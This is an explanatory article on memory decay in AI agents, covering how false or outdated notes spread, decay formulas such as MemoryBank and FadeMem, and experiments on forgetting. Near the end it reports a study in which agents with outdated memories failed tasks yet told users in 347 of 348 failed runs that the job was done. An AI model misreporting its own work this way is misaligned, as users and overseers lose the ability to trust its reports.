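# Memory decay in AI agents: whether forgetting corrects errors, and what it costs

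## How a stored mistake spreads through an agent's memory

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and reading the results. Many agents keep written notes from one task to the next. Memory decay is any rule that makes a note less likely to be kept or retrieved as it ages or goes unused. Designers took the idea from the forgetting curve, which the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described for human memory in 1885, mainly to save space and make agents behave more naturally. But a rule that removes old notes also removes wrong ones, so decay may correct errors by accident. Whether it does depends on what happens to a wrong note after it is stored.

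### Retrieving, acting and writing back

An agent needs notes because its model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, so the model does not learn from its own work. The model can use its earlier work only if a record of it is in the context window, the limited text the model reads before each response. External memory is whatever the agent writes outside the model, in plain files or a database, to read in a later session.

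Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes a simple memory system for Claude models. Claude looks through a directory of memory files before starting a task, saves what it learns there as it works, and reads the files back in later conversations. The system also tells Claude to assume that its context might reset at any moment and that it would then lose any progress it hasn't saved to the files.

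Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the loop as two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t, the agent receives an input x, and a retrieval function R picks out the part of the memory M that seems relevant to it. The model π chooses an action a from the input, the retrieved notes and the current goals g. An update function U then produces the next memory from the old one, the input, the action, the environment's response o and any score r. Each memory therefore affects the next one both directly and through the action. Du writes that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

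The model itself writes most of what is in an agent's memory store. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a study of how to erase agent memories, reports that in one run the model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of LoCoMo, a standard set of long conversations. This type of memory software shows the model its older memories each time it writes new ones, so an old mistake can pass into a new memory.

### Kinds of record, and two ways to be wrong

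A record is one item in the memory. The most direct kind is an observation, such as what a tool returned or what the user typed. A task log combines observations with the agent's own actions and the outcome. A summary condenses several logs. An inferred rule goes further because it covers cases that have not happened yet. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1, and the agent then records that the user prefers DD/MM/YYYY. That rule is a reasonable inference, but the agent did not observe it directly. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distrust such inferences enough to propose an agent that keeps its logs and discards every rule after a single use.

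Claude Code, a programming agent, writes itself notes on the user's corrections and preferences. According to Anthropic, the program deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or the model edits or deletes them. A conclusion can therefore remain in the notes after the transcript showing how the agent reached it is gone.

A false record was wrong when the agent wrote it, while an outdated one has become wrong since. Logicians who study belief change similarly distinguish revising a belief about an unchanged situation from updating a belief because the situation has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 cases of outdated records in which nobody announces the change. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant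 that then recommends a bike route has missed that the user probably can't cycle for now. The best model tested, in spring 2026, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

A record that was true when stored but has since gone out of date misleads an agent that reads it as much as one that was false from the start.

### The payment tool

In an invented example, an agent orders stock for a small online shop and pays suppliers through a tool that has no limit on order size. The agent tries to pay $140, but a brief network fault causes the request to time out. All its earlier payments happened to be under $100, so it notes that the tool rejects orders over $100.

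| Day | What the agent does | Record it writes | Kind | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Tries to pay $140; the tool times out | "Payment of $140: no reply" | Observation | Yes |
| 1 | Explains the timeout to itself | "The payment tool rejects orders over $100" | Inferred rule | No |
| 3 | Retrieves the rule; splits a $180 order in two | "Paid 2 × $90 to stay under the limit; both went through" | Task log | The payments, yes; the reason, no |
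| 7 | Condenses the week's logs | "Orders over $100 must be split. Splitting always works" | Summary | The first sentence, no |
| 12 | Retrieves the summary; finds that supplier B accepts only single payments | "Supplier B is no use for large orders" | Inferred rule | No |

By day 12, four records contain or depend on the same falsehood. The last three are descendants of the first, meaning that the first influenced what the agent wrote in them. The note about supplier B does not mention the payment tool, so a search for notes on payment limits could easily miss it.

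The split payments do nothing to undermine the rule. A $90 payment succeeds if the limit is real, and it succeeds just the same if there is no limit. In the terms of Bayes' rule,

P(limit | success) / P(no limit | success) = [P(success | limit) / P(success | no limit)] × [P(limit) / P(no limit)]

and the factor in the first brackets on the right equals 1. A hundred successful split orders leave the odds where they stood on day 1, although the summary from day 7 makes them sound like a track record. Only a payment above $100 could tell the two explanations apart, and the agent no longer makes any.

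Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, call this pattern self-reinforcing error. In their example, which resembles the shop case, an agent meets repeated timeouts from a service, stores the conclusion that the service failed, and avoids it in later sessions. They place the error at the point where the agent writes the memory. The evidence fit both a lasting failure and a temporary one, but the agent stored only the first explanation, so it has no record that retrying might work. Du describes the same problem and adds that the harm grows the longer an agent runs, since a false conclusion may influence thousands of later decisions.

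In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned goal. The context reset every hour, and only the agents' files carried over. One agent wrongly recorded that the command for placing blocks could not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers later asked for the tallest possible tower, that agent was among the weakest builders. Its scores over repeated runs rose significantly after the researchers erased every mention of the belief from its files. Another agent had recorded as fact that it could not place a certain rock. It discovered the mistake only because it happened to try again at a different height, and the rock then helped it reach the highest point on the island.

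In the tower experiment, deletion alone improved performance, which suggests that forgetting can help. But the researchers knew which belief was false and removed all of it, whereas a decay rule does not identify false beliefs or ensure that they are completely removed.

### What correcting an error involves

Someone or something has to notice an error before it can be corrected. In the shop, the error goes unnoticed because no contrary evidence arrives, but an agent can also miss an error when the evidence is in plain view. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) re-examined logs from an older agent that ran GPT-3.5 in a text game of household chores. After each failed attempt, the agent wrote a diagnosis to read before the next one, and the game restated the correct task every time. In one case the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all fourteen diagnoses concerned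 a tomato and a microwave. Across the sixteen cases where the agent mostly repeated itself, none of its 121 diagnoses named the right object. However, wiping its memory helped in only two of the sixteen cases, which it then solved at the first attempt instead of needing seven and eight. It failed the other fourteen with or without memory. A later model, GPT-4o-mini, named the right object every time.

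Once the agent notices the mistake, it needs a better belief to replace the old one. "The payment tool works" is true, but Liao and colleagues point out that an agent that simply swaps one unqualified conclusion for its opposite will switch back at the next temporary fault. "The tool has no size limit, and it sometimes times out" would hold up better against such faults.

Correcting a wrong fact doesn't remove the conclusions an agent has already drawn from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated supply-chain assistant 24 facts, six of them wrong, and let it store conclusions drawn from them before correcting the wrong facts. When they corrected a fact but left the bad conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of later test questions correctly. When they removed the conclusion too, it answered 99.6% correctly. Replacing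 the conclusion with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the errors. The gap widened the longer they waited to correct the fact, because the assistant had drawn more conclusions from it by then. Only about a quarter of the conclusions in the experiment still held a wrong answer after the correction, so not all of them need repair. In the shop example, the record that two payments of $90 went through is still true, but the note on supplier B has to be removed.

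Entries derived from a stored mistake are hard to find. Truth maintenance systems, AI programs dating from the 1970s, stored the reasons for each derived fact so that the fact could be withdrawn when a reason no longer held. Free-form prose notes don't include these links unless a designer adds them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that one fact may be in raw logs, summaries, search indexes, cached prompts and stored skills at once, and that a summary that drops detail also destroys the trail needed for a repair.

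Last, the agent should remember that it made the mistake. If the shop agent keeps a note that it once mistook a timeout for a spending limit, it has some protection against repeating the error the next time a large order times out. Without the note, it is as likely to draw the wrong conclusion as it was on day 1.

Designers don't ordinarily build decay to correct mistakes. It depends on a record's age and how often the agent has used it, and sometimes on a score for importance, but not on whether the record is true. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that haven't been accessed for a long time as a housekeeping measure, alongside advice on capping file sizes. Du proposes something like decay as a remedy for mistaken conclusions, with confidence falling unless confirming evidence arrives. That might work for many errors, but in the shop example an agent could easily count each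 split payment as confirmation.

### Persisting, recurring and dropping out

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) follows two wrong claims through one recorded episode. The agent keeps a single running summary instead of separate records. At every step, the model rewrites this summary from the previous summary, the last action and the new observation. At one point, the summary placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance, but the new observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. When the model rewrote the summary, it corrected the room but kept the mistake about the pot.

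The false claim about the pot persisted over the following steps, although the agent repeatedly observed an empty pot. The claim about the room, which had been corrected, later became wrong again. The wording about the pot eventually grew ambiguous, and then the pot disappeared from the summary, which had never recorded that it was empty. Choi and colleagues selected this single episode after the fact from a baseline agent, so it shows that these outcomes can occur, but not how often. The pot also dropped out through rewriting, whereas a decay rule would have removed it because of age or disuse, but in both cases the memory no longer mentions the pot.

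The final summary contains no error about the pot, so someone who inspects only that summary may score it as a success, but the agent has not learned that the pot is empty. If it needs the pot, it has to look again or guess, and a model that described the pot wrongly once may do so again, as it did with the room. Any conclusions the agent drew from the imaginary substance remain wherever it wrote them. Losing a true claim would have left the same gap, and Choi and colleagues warn that discarding history can remove needed facts along with errors.

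Losing a mistaken rule can still do some good. If the shop agent loses its rule about the $100 limit, and no descendant brings the rule back, it may try to pay $150 and succeed. Forgetting would then have allowed a test that the rule had prevented, and the agent would behave correctly without having detected its earlier mistake.

Does decay reduce the false beliefs that build up in an agent's memory, counting both the original record and the beliefs derived from it? And what does the agent lose, both in true information and in knowledge that an error occurred?

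## The rules that decide which memories fade

### What the forgetting curve measures

Ebbinghaus memorized lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then measured how much less work he needed to relearn them. He tested delays of up to 31 days. After 20 minutes he saved 58% of the original effort. The savings fell quickly in the first hours and then levelled off.

Designers of agent memory often approximate this curve with an exponential, in which a memory loses the same fraction of its remaining strength every day. In 1991 the psychologists Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, showed that an exponential fits Ebbinghaus's own data badly. A power function fits much better:

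P = 47.56 × T^(−0.126)

Here P is the savings in percent and T is the delay in hours. The formula gives about 25% after a week and 21% after 31 days. An exponential that passed through 58% at 20 minutes and 25% at one week would leave only about 1.4% after 31 days. OceanBase's *From Neurons to Code*, which explains how the database company designed forgetting into its memory software, states that an exponential approximates the data just as well, but the results at long delays contradict this.

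Anderson and Schooler also asked why forgetting takes this shape. They reasoned that, because searching a very large memory takes effort, an efficient memory would consider items in descending order of need probability p, the chance that a person needs the item now. It would stop when p × G fell below C, where G is the gain from a successful retrieval and C is the cost of considering one more item.

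To see how need changes over time, they counted words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, words that adults spoke to children, and the senders of nearly five years of Anderson's email. They used each item's appearances over 100 days (or 100 utterances, for the speech) to predict whether it would appear in the next day or utterance. A headline word's chance of appearing on day 101 was about equal to the share of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. The odds also fell with the time since the last appearance, and in all three sources they followed a power function, as human forgetting does.

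Human forgetting therefore tracks how likely a person is to need an item again, not whether the item is true. When "Qaddafi" appeared in a headline, Anderson and Schooler counted it as a demand on the reader's memory, whether or not the headline was accurate. In the shop example, the agent looks for its rule about the $100 limit whenever a large order comes in. The rule is false but likely to be needed, so a memory that estimated need perfectly would keep it.

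### MemoryBank

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, brought the curve into the memory of a language model. Their chatbot, SiliconFriend, stores dated conversations, daily summaries and a portrait of the user's personality. Retention follows

R = e^(−t/S)

where R is the fraction of the memory retained, t is the time since the chatbot learned or last recalled it, and S is its strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0.

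If t is in days, a memory the chatbot has never recalled has R = e^(−7), or about 0.001, after a week. A memory with S = 4 has R = e^(−1.75), or about 0.17, a week after its last recall. When Ebbinghaus relearned nonsense syllables after a week, he needed about a quarter less effort than he had the first time.

Zhong and colleagues call their formula "an exploratory and highly simplified memory updating model". They included it because they thought a companion that forgets old and rarely mentioned things would seem more natural.

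Zhong and colleagues' test does not show whether forgetting helped, because they did not compare any version of the chatbot with and without it. They had ChatGPT play 15 users over 10 days of conversation, then wrote 194 questions about what had come up, half in English and half in Chinese. Human annotators scored three versions of the chatbot, each with a different language model. The versions retrieved the right memory for 71% to 86% of the questions. In one example, a user asks on May 10 what the chatbot had recommended for stress on May 3, and all three versions answer correctly. If t is in days and the memory was not recalled in between, its retention would have been 0.001. So either something had refreshed the memory during the week, or forgetting was switched off or much slower in that test.

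The program also needs a rule for using R to decide whether to forget a memory. Zhong and colleagues write only that the chatbot forgets a recalled memory "with a lower probability", which suggests a random draw. If the program makes a draw every day, the chances of survival multiply, so the memory with S = 4 has less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all seven draws through day 7, compared with 17% if the program makes a single draw on that day.

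Later designers had to fill in these details. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) copies the formula, counts t in days since the last use, and deletes any memory whose R is below a fixed threshold. Its tests did not simulate the passage of time, so they did not measure the effects of forgetting either. *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (November 2026) describes another system that uses the same decay as MemoryBank, which has now been adopted more widely than the evidence supports.

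MemoryBank also ignores the spacing between uses, which Anderson and Schooler found to matter. Among items that had appeared exactly twice in 100 days, the chance of another appearance fell sooner when the two appearances were close together than when they were far apart. They suggested that a burst of use some time ago probably marks a passing topic. MemoryBank only counts recalls, so ten in one afternoon raise S as much as ten spread over a year. If an agent consults a mistaken note repeatedly during one difficult job, the note will fade as slowly as one it has used regularly for a long time.

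### Recency as part of a search score

A memory can also fade without any deletion. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town in which a language model plays the residents. When a resident needs to remember something, the program ranks its memories by a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × recency + w₂ × importance + w₃ × relevance

Relevance measures how closely a memory matches the current situation. Importance is a rating the model gives the memory when storing it. Recency is λʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the resident last retrieved the memory and λ is slightly below 1. The resident then sees only the highest-ranked memories.

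*GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, uses the same kind of recency score, with time in days. With λ = 0.90, the score is 0.48 after a week and 0.04 after 30 days; with λ = 0.95, it is 0.70 after a week and 0.21 after 30 days. These scores match MemoryBank's exponential with S fixed at about 9.5 and 19.5 days, so a new memory fades far more slowly in *GATSim* than in MemoryBank. *GATSim* also gives each memory an expiry date that depends on its importance.

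*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents a shorter version as general practice:

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × recency

It recommends fast decay for customer service, where preferences change quickly, and slow decay for law and medicine. It also claims that when old and new information conflict, a preference for recent memories "naturally prefers current truth". That would be more plausible if recency were measured from when the agent wrote the record, but this formula, like the one in *Generative Agents*, measures it from the last access. An outdated record that the agent read this morning therefore gets a higher recency score than a correction it wrote last week and hasn't opened since.

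### FadeMem

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, combine age, use and importance in one system. Each memory has a strength v between 0 and 1, which falls with age:

v(t) = v(0) × exp(−λ × (t − τ)^β)

Here t is the current day, τ is the day the agent created the memory, λ is the decay rate and β sets the shape of the curve. The rate depends on the memory's importance I:

λ = λ_base × exp(−μ × I)

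Wei and colleagues set λ_base to 0.1 per day. The constant μ controls how much importance slows the decay. Importance is itself a weighted sum:

I = a × relevance + b × f/(1 + f) + c × recency

Relevance is the memory's similarity to the recent conversation, and recency falls exponentially with the memory's age. The term f counts how often the agent has accessed the memory, giving more weight to recent accesses. It appears as f/(1 + f). The first few accesses raise this fraction most, and it never exceeds 1.

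FadeMem sorts memories into two layers. A memory enters the long-term layer when its importance reaches 0.7, and it drops into the short-term layer when its importance falls below 0.3. The gap between the two thresholds stops memories from moving back and forth. In the long-term layer β is 0.8, so decay slows with age, and in the short-term layer it is 1.2, so decay speeds up.

A memory loses half its strength in (ln 2 / λ)^(1/β) days. At an importance of zero, this half-life is 11.25 days in the long-term layer and 5.02 days in the short-term layer. The long-term figure is only a baseline, because a memory needs an importance of 0.7 to enter that layer. At that importance, the half-life would be about 27 days, taking μ = 1 for illustration.

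Each access then strengthens the memory:

v_new = v + Δv × (1 − v) × exp(−n/N)

Δv is the basic size of the boost, n is the number of accesses within a recent window of days, and N controls how quickly repeated accesses lose their effect. If the strength v is 0.4 and Δv is 0.5, an access raises v to 0.70 when n = 0, but only to 0.51 when n = N. In MemoryBank, by contrast, every recall adds a full point to S.

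FadeMem's decay formula counts a memory's age from the day it was created, even if the agent has used it since. The boost changes the memory's current strength, but the formula calculates strength from v(0) and the creation date. The equations don't specify how the boost carries over to the next day, so a programmer has to decide.

FadeMem deletes a memory when its strength falls below a threshold or when the agent hasn't used it for too long, which cut storage by 45% in Wei and colleagues' tests. When a new memory arrives, a language model compares it with similar older ones. If it finds a contradiction, the program weakens the older memory, and weakens it more when the age gap is larger, up to a cap. This helps when the newer memory is correct, but if the agent has just recorded a mistake, the same step weakens the true record that contradicts it.

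FadeMem also merges groups of similar memories and divides the decay rate of the result by 1 + log(k), where k is the number of memories in the group, on the reasoning that a consolidated memory should last longer. In the shop, the false rule, the log of the split payment and the weekly summary all concern the same supposed limit. If the program merged these three records, the result would fade at less than half the usual rate, assuming a natural logarithm. Yet the log and the summary repeat the limit only because the agent had already accepted the rule.

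### The Weibull curve

FadeMem's decay formula has the form of a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, write the curve as

w = exp(−(Δτ/η)^κ)

where w is the weight a memory still has, Δτ is the time since the agent last retrieved it successfully, η is a time scale and κ is a shape parameter. When Δτ equals η, the weight is 0.37 whatever the value of κ. With κ = 1, the curve is an ordinary exponential. A value below 1 gives a steep early drop and a long tail, which is closer to what Ebbinghaus measured. A value above 1 keeps the weight high for a while and then lets it fall quickly.

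In these terms, a FadeMem memory of zero importance has η = 17.8 days and κ = 0.8 in the long-term layer, and η = 6.8 days and κ = 1.2 in the short-term layer. After 30 days without being accessed, it would keep 22% of its strength under the long-term settings and 0.3% under the short-term ones.

Lam and colleagues justify the curve by saying that it lets a system discard items "less likely to remain valid". But the curve depends on the time since an item was last retrieved, and a fact does not become less valid just because the system hasn't retrieved it. For example, a user with a nut allergy still has it after six months in which nobody mentioned food.

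*Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) uses the Weibull curve in a way that fits this justification better. The system stores facts as links in a graph and estimates the curve from the history of which facts newer ones have replaced. The estimate uses the exact lifetime of each replaced fact and treats the current age of each fact still in force as its minimum lifetime. Age is measured from when the system records the fact. The curve gives the probability that a fact is still in force at a given age, and its parameters can differ between kinds of fact.

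This is a reasonable way to estimate when a record goes out of date, but it is much less useful for a record that was false from the start. Nothing in the shop ever replaces the false rule about the $100 limit, so the method would count it as a fact that has lasted and would estimate that similar facts last slightly longer too.

### What drives the decay

The formulas differ most in which factors they use. The simplest use only age. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) describes six forgetting policies, including first-in-first-out, which removes the oldest record when space runs short. *EvolveMem* (2026) lowers a record's rank as the record ages, using a half-life measured in days. A language model can adjust the half-life or turn the decay off after diagnosing the system's answers.

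Other rules depend on how long a memory has gone unused. Alqithami's least-recently-used policy removes the record the agent has gone longest without reading. The recency score in *Generative Agents* and MemoryBank's t also track this time, since both reset when the agent retrieves the memory.

*DMF* (2026), a memory system for chatbots, measures a memory's age by the number of interactions since it was recorded, rather than by days. This is so that a user who pauses for an hour and then resumes does not lose memories when nothing new has happened. But memories also do not fade while a user takes a month's holiday, even if events during that month have made some of them wrong.

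Importance usually changes the speed of decay and does not cause it. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) keeps MemoryBank's formula but calculates the strength S from several quantities:

S = α × log(1 + uses) + β × importance + γ × confirmations + δ × emotional salience

with a minimum value below which S cannot fall. Because of the logarithm, the tenth use adds much less than the first. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* describes this as the spacing effect, but the formula contains only a count of uses and no information about the gaps between them.

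An importance score depends on the quality of the judgement used to assign it. Simsek (2026) points out in *When to Forget* that scores assigned when a memory is written are not updated, and that systems that do revise their memories rely on a model's opinion or on structural rules of thumb. Neither kind of system uses the results the agent got when it relied on a memory.

| System | Where the clock starts | What slows the decay | What happens to a faded record |
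| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Last recall | Each recall | The system forgets it, with rising probability |
| *Generative Agents* | Last retrieval | Nothing, but importance adds to the score | It ranks lower |
| *EvolveMem* | Creation | A longer half-life | It ranks lower |
| Wei and colleagues | Creation | Importance, access and merging | The system deletes it |
| Lam and colleagues | Last successful retrieval | A larger η | The system prunes or archives it |
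| *Not All Memories Age the Same* | Recording of the fact | A history of few replacements | It ranks lower |

Two of these systems use an input related to truth. Confirmations in *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* could track truth if they came from independent evidence, though an agent might count its own split payments as confirmations. The replacement history in *Not All Memories Age the Same* tracks change in the world.

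Whether decay is timed from a record's creation or its last retrieval can decide whether an error outlasts the evidence against it. The shop agent's false rule and its true observation of the timeout both date from day 1, but the agent retrieved only the rule, on day 3. If decay depends only on age, both records fade together. Under MemoryBank's formula, by day 12 the observation has S = 1 and t = 11, so R is about 0.00002. The false rule has S = 2 and t = 9, so R is about 0.011. Both values are small, but the false rule's is more than 600 times larger. The observation is also the only record that would let someone see that the agent had mistaken a fault for a limit.

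Importance ratings could widen the difference. If a model rated both records on day 1, it would probably rate a spending limit higher than a single timeout, because a limit would affect every large order.

### Lowering, hiding and deleting

A system can lower a faded record's rank in search results, move it somewhere the agent doesn't normally look, or delete it. *Always-On Agents* finds that lowering the rank is the most common approach and warns that such a record "is still present and still retrievable under the right query". The survey treats this as a privacy problem, since a user who asks a system to forget something expects it to be gone. A mistake that has only been ranked lower can also still be retrieved.

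How far a record's score can fall with age depends on whether the formula adds similarity and recency or multiplies them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds them, and with α = 0.8, a record that loses all its recency drops by only 0.2. Suppose the shop agent searches for payment limits and the false rule has a similarity of 0.9. The rule scores at least 0.72 however old it is, while a brand-new note with a similarity of 0.3 scores 0.44. *Not All Memories Age the Same* multiplies similarity by freshness, each raised to an adjustable power. With both powers at 1 and a freshness of 0.04, the false rule would score 0.036 and the new note 0.3. Multiplication can therefore push a closely matching record below the cutoff, but it lowers the score of a true record of the same age by the same factor.

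Hiding a record takes it out of ordinary use without destroying it. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* sorts records into bands by R. A record is active while R is above 0.8, passes through two intermediate bands, enters the archive at 0.2 and counts as forgotten at 0.05, after about 3 × S. Lam and colleagues likewise let a system prune or archive whatever falls below their threshold. A person can later check an archive for a suspected error, or restore a true record that faded too soon.

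Deletion normally uses the same score as the milder treatments, plus a threshold. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this passive decay from active deletion, in which a system removes particular content for a stated reason, such as a user's request or a security risk. Active deletion requires someone or something to identify the content first. Because decay doesn't, it could remove a mistake that nobody has noticed, such as the rule about the $100 limit.

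Deleting that rule would also let the agent test it with a large payment. If the program only lowers the rule's rank, the rule is most likely to return when the agent searches for payment limits before placing a large order, which is when the rule does the most harm.

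## How long a false memory lasts under decay

Deleting the shop agent's rule about the $100 limit would let the agent try a large payment again, but by then other records may contain copies of the rule. A small invented model illustrates how the outcome depends on the deletion policy, though none of the systems described so far works exactly this way.

### Counting the copies

The agent retrieves a false record at random moments, r times a day on average. Each time, it has probability c of writing a new record that contains the same falsehood. The agent retrieves the new record as often as the old one and deletes it under the same rule, and no one corrects any record.

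Let m be the average number of copies that one false record leaves before the agent deletes it. Those copies leave m² copies of their own on average, which in turn leave m³, and so on. If m is below 1, the error dies out after producing 1/(1 − m) records on average, counting the original. If m is above 1, the number of false records tends to grow.

Suppose the agent deletes every record at a fixed age of T days. It retrieves the record rT times on average before then, so

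m = c × r × T

Now suppose it deletes a record only after T days without a retrieval, so that each retrieval restarts the clock. With random retrievals, any one gap lasts longer than T days with probability e^(−rT). On average it takes e^(rT) gaps to reach one that long. All the gaps before it end in a retrieval, which makes e^(rT) − 1 retrievals, and

m = c × (e^(rT) − 1)

With T = 10 days and c = 0.1, the two rules give:

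| Retrievals per day | Deletion rule | Average life of a record | Copies per record (m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | At age 10 days | 10 days | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | After 10 days unused | 295 days | 14.7 |
| 0.05 | At age 10 days | 10 days | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | After 10 days unused | 13 days | 0.065 |

The choice of deletion rule hardly matters for a record the agent uses every 20 days. If the agent uses the record every other day, the error dies out under deletion by age but spreads in about 93% of cases under deletion by disuse. The agent has to retrieve the record about every four days for m to pass 1 under the disuse rule, and every day under the age rule.

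Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. Anderson and Schooler found that real demand tends to come in bursts, and the long gaps between bursts would let the disuse rule delete some records sooner. A search also returns only a few records at a time, so the copies would eventually compete for places in the results and stop multiplying. By then they would also be taking places that could have gone to true records. Deleting the original at that stage would leave the copies in memory, and Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can derive the same mistake again from its logs.

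### How recall entrenches a memory

Recalling a memory prolongs it more under MemoryBank than under the disuse rule, because each recall also raises the memory's strength S by 1. Suppose the chatbot deletes a memory once its retention falls below 0.1, using a fixed threshold as in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*.

Retention is R = e^(−t/S), so it reaches 0.1 after S × ln 10 days, or about 2.3 × S. The chatbot therefore has 2.3 days to recall a new memory before losing it. After one recall it has 4.6 days, after two 6.9 days, and so on. If recalls again come at random, r times a day, the nth wait is too long with probability e^(−r × n × ln 10), which equals 0.1^(rn). The memory lasts forever only if it survives every wait:

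P(never forgotten) = (1 − 0.1^r) × (1 − 0.1^(2r)) × (1 − 0.1^(3r)) × …

For a memory that the chatbot recalls every two days on average, the first factors are 0.68, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99, and the product of all the factors is about 0.59. Almost all the risk comes in the first three waits. For a memory it recalls every ten days, the first factors are 0.21, 0.37 and 0.50, and the product is about 0.004. Recalling a memory five times as often makes it about 140 times as likely to become permanent.

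A permanent false record can keep producing copies without limit, so under this rule the average number of copies is infinite for any r and c above zero. That average is misleading for rarely used records, since 99.6% of those recalled every ten days disappear.

How long a false memory lasts depends on how quickly its strength grows with use. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3*, strength rises only with the logarithm of the number of uses. Suppose the weight on that logarithm is 1, the other terms stay fixed, and the agent forgets a memory when R falls to 0.05. After n uses, the probability that the memory is forgotten before its next use is approximately proportional to (1 + n)^(−3r), where r is the average number of uses per day. These probabilities have a finite sum only if r is above about a third. A memory that the agent recalls less than about once every three days is therefore certain to disappear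 eventually, while one it recalls more often has some chance of lasting forever.

### Whether use is a sign of value

In these calculations, a true record would last as long as the false one. Decay can favour true records only if the agent uses them more than false ones, or if new observations replace lost true records more readily than lost false ones.

Frequent use is weak evidence that a record is valuable, partly because use leads to more use. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a memory system that raises a record's importance after good answers, and notes that records already retrieved "receive more opportunities to gain credit". The system offsets this with a search bonus that is largest for records it has seldom retrieved.

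Hu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Index Evolution for Agents*, tested something close to the opposite of recall refresh. Each time the memory software retrieved a record, they lowered that record's score in later searches, up to a limit. Answers on LoCoMo, the set of long conversations, improved with all five memory systems, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. They should have become worse if frequently retrieved records were the most valuable. When the researchers instead raised the scores of those records in a keyword search, the gain disappeared. Many of the frequently retrieved records seem to have been near matches that crowded out the one needed to answer the question.

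However, the same penalty reduced accuracy with three of the five systems on a test of group conversations. Hu and colleagues also trained a small model to choose which retrieved records to penalize, and it improved results in all fifteen combinations of system and test. These tests measure whether a search finds the relevant record, not whether the record is true, so they are only indirect evidence about false memories. They do show that a frequently retrieved record can be either useful or a nuisance.

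Retrieving a bad record can lower its score if the refresh depends on results. Simsek simulated a memory in which each record's score depended on how tasks turned out after its retrieval, and high-scoring records were retrieved more often. Over 10,000 episodes, frequent retrieval exposed bad records to more failures, which lowered their scores even if they had started high. The final scores matched the records' real usefulness about as well as when the program retrieved all records equally often (correlations of about 0.90 and 0.89, respectively). The simulated world did not change over time, and failures were visible. In the shop, however, the split payments succeed, so the false rule would keep a good score.

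### What fresh observation can replace

The best argument for decay is that an agent keeps encountering the same truths, whereas a particular mistake arises only by accident. This argument works even if true records aren't used more than false ones. Suppose an agent comes across a certain true fact every five days on average and makes a certain mistake every 100 days on average. If it deletes every record after ten days, it has the fact on file 86% of the time and the mistake only 10% of the time. If it never deletes anything, then after a year it almost certainly has the fact, but it also has a 97% chance of having the mistake.

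The argument for forgetting is even stronger when a false belief keeps the agent from testing it. Suppose the shop gets a large order every five days, one in twenty large payments times out, and the agent wrongly concludes each time that there is a payment limit. Without forgetting, it stays wrong permanently after the first timeout. If it drops the rule after ten days, it tries again, usually succeeds, and goes another 100 days on average before the next fault, so it is wrong about 9% of the time. If the limit were real, forgetting would lead to one rejected payment about every 15 days, which is acceptable if a rejected payment does no harm.

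This calculation assumes deletion by age. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a memory after ten days without retrieval. Each large order then makes the agent retrieve the false rule, which resets the clock just when the agent might have tested the rule. If large orders arrive every five days on average, the rule lasts an average of 32 days. If they arrive every other day, it lasts 295 days. A busy shop would therefore wait the longest to try again, although it has the most to gain from doing so.

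Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, provide the strongest evidence that an agent can do better with no memory than with a bad one. They gave six models tasks on a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, then changed one detail of a service without notice. For example, they renamed the calendar's participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name, but saved the event without participants.

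The agents could look up the new rules at any time. When the documentation was complete, agents new to the task succeeded 88% to 100% of the time, while those that had done a similar task before the change succeeded only 26% to 49% of the time. The experienced agents repeated their old request, and at most 6% searched the documentation first. Their memories were outdated rather than false from the start, but the agents had as little reason to doubt them as false ones. Their success rate fell with experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

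In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that it had done the job. A rule that refreshes a memory after each apparently successful use would therefore have preserved the outdated method.

Wiping an agent's memory does not always help. When the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents with valid experience 100%, and agents with outdated experience 23%. At these rates, wiping the memory would improve the success rate only if the memory was out of date about half the time or more. In another set of tasks, the agent needed details from the earlier job, such as who was on a review panel, and without them it succeeded in 3% to 10% of cases. The note with the old field name also held the panel's names, so deleting it would have removed both.

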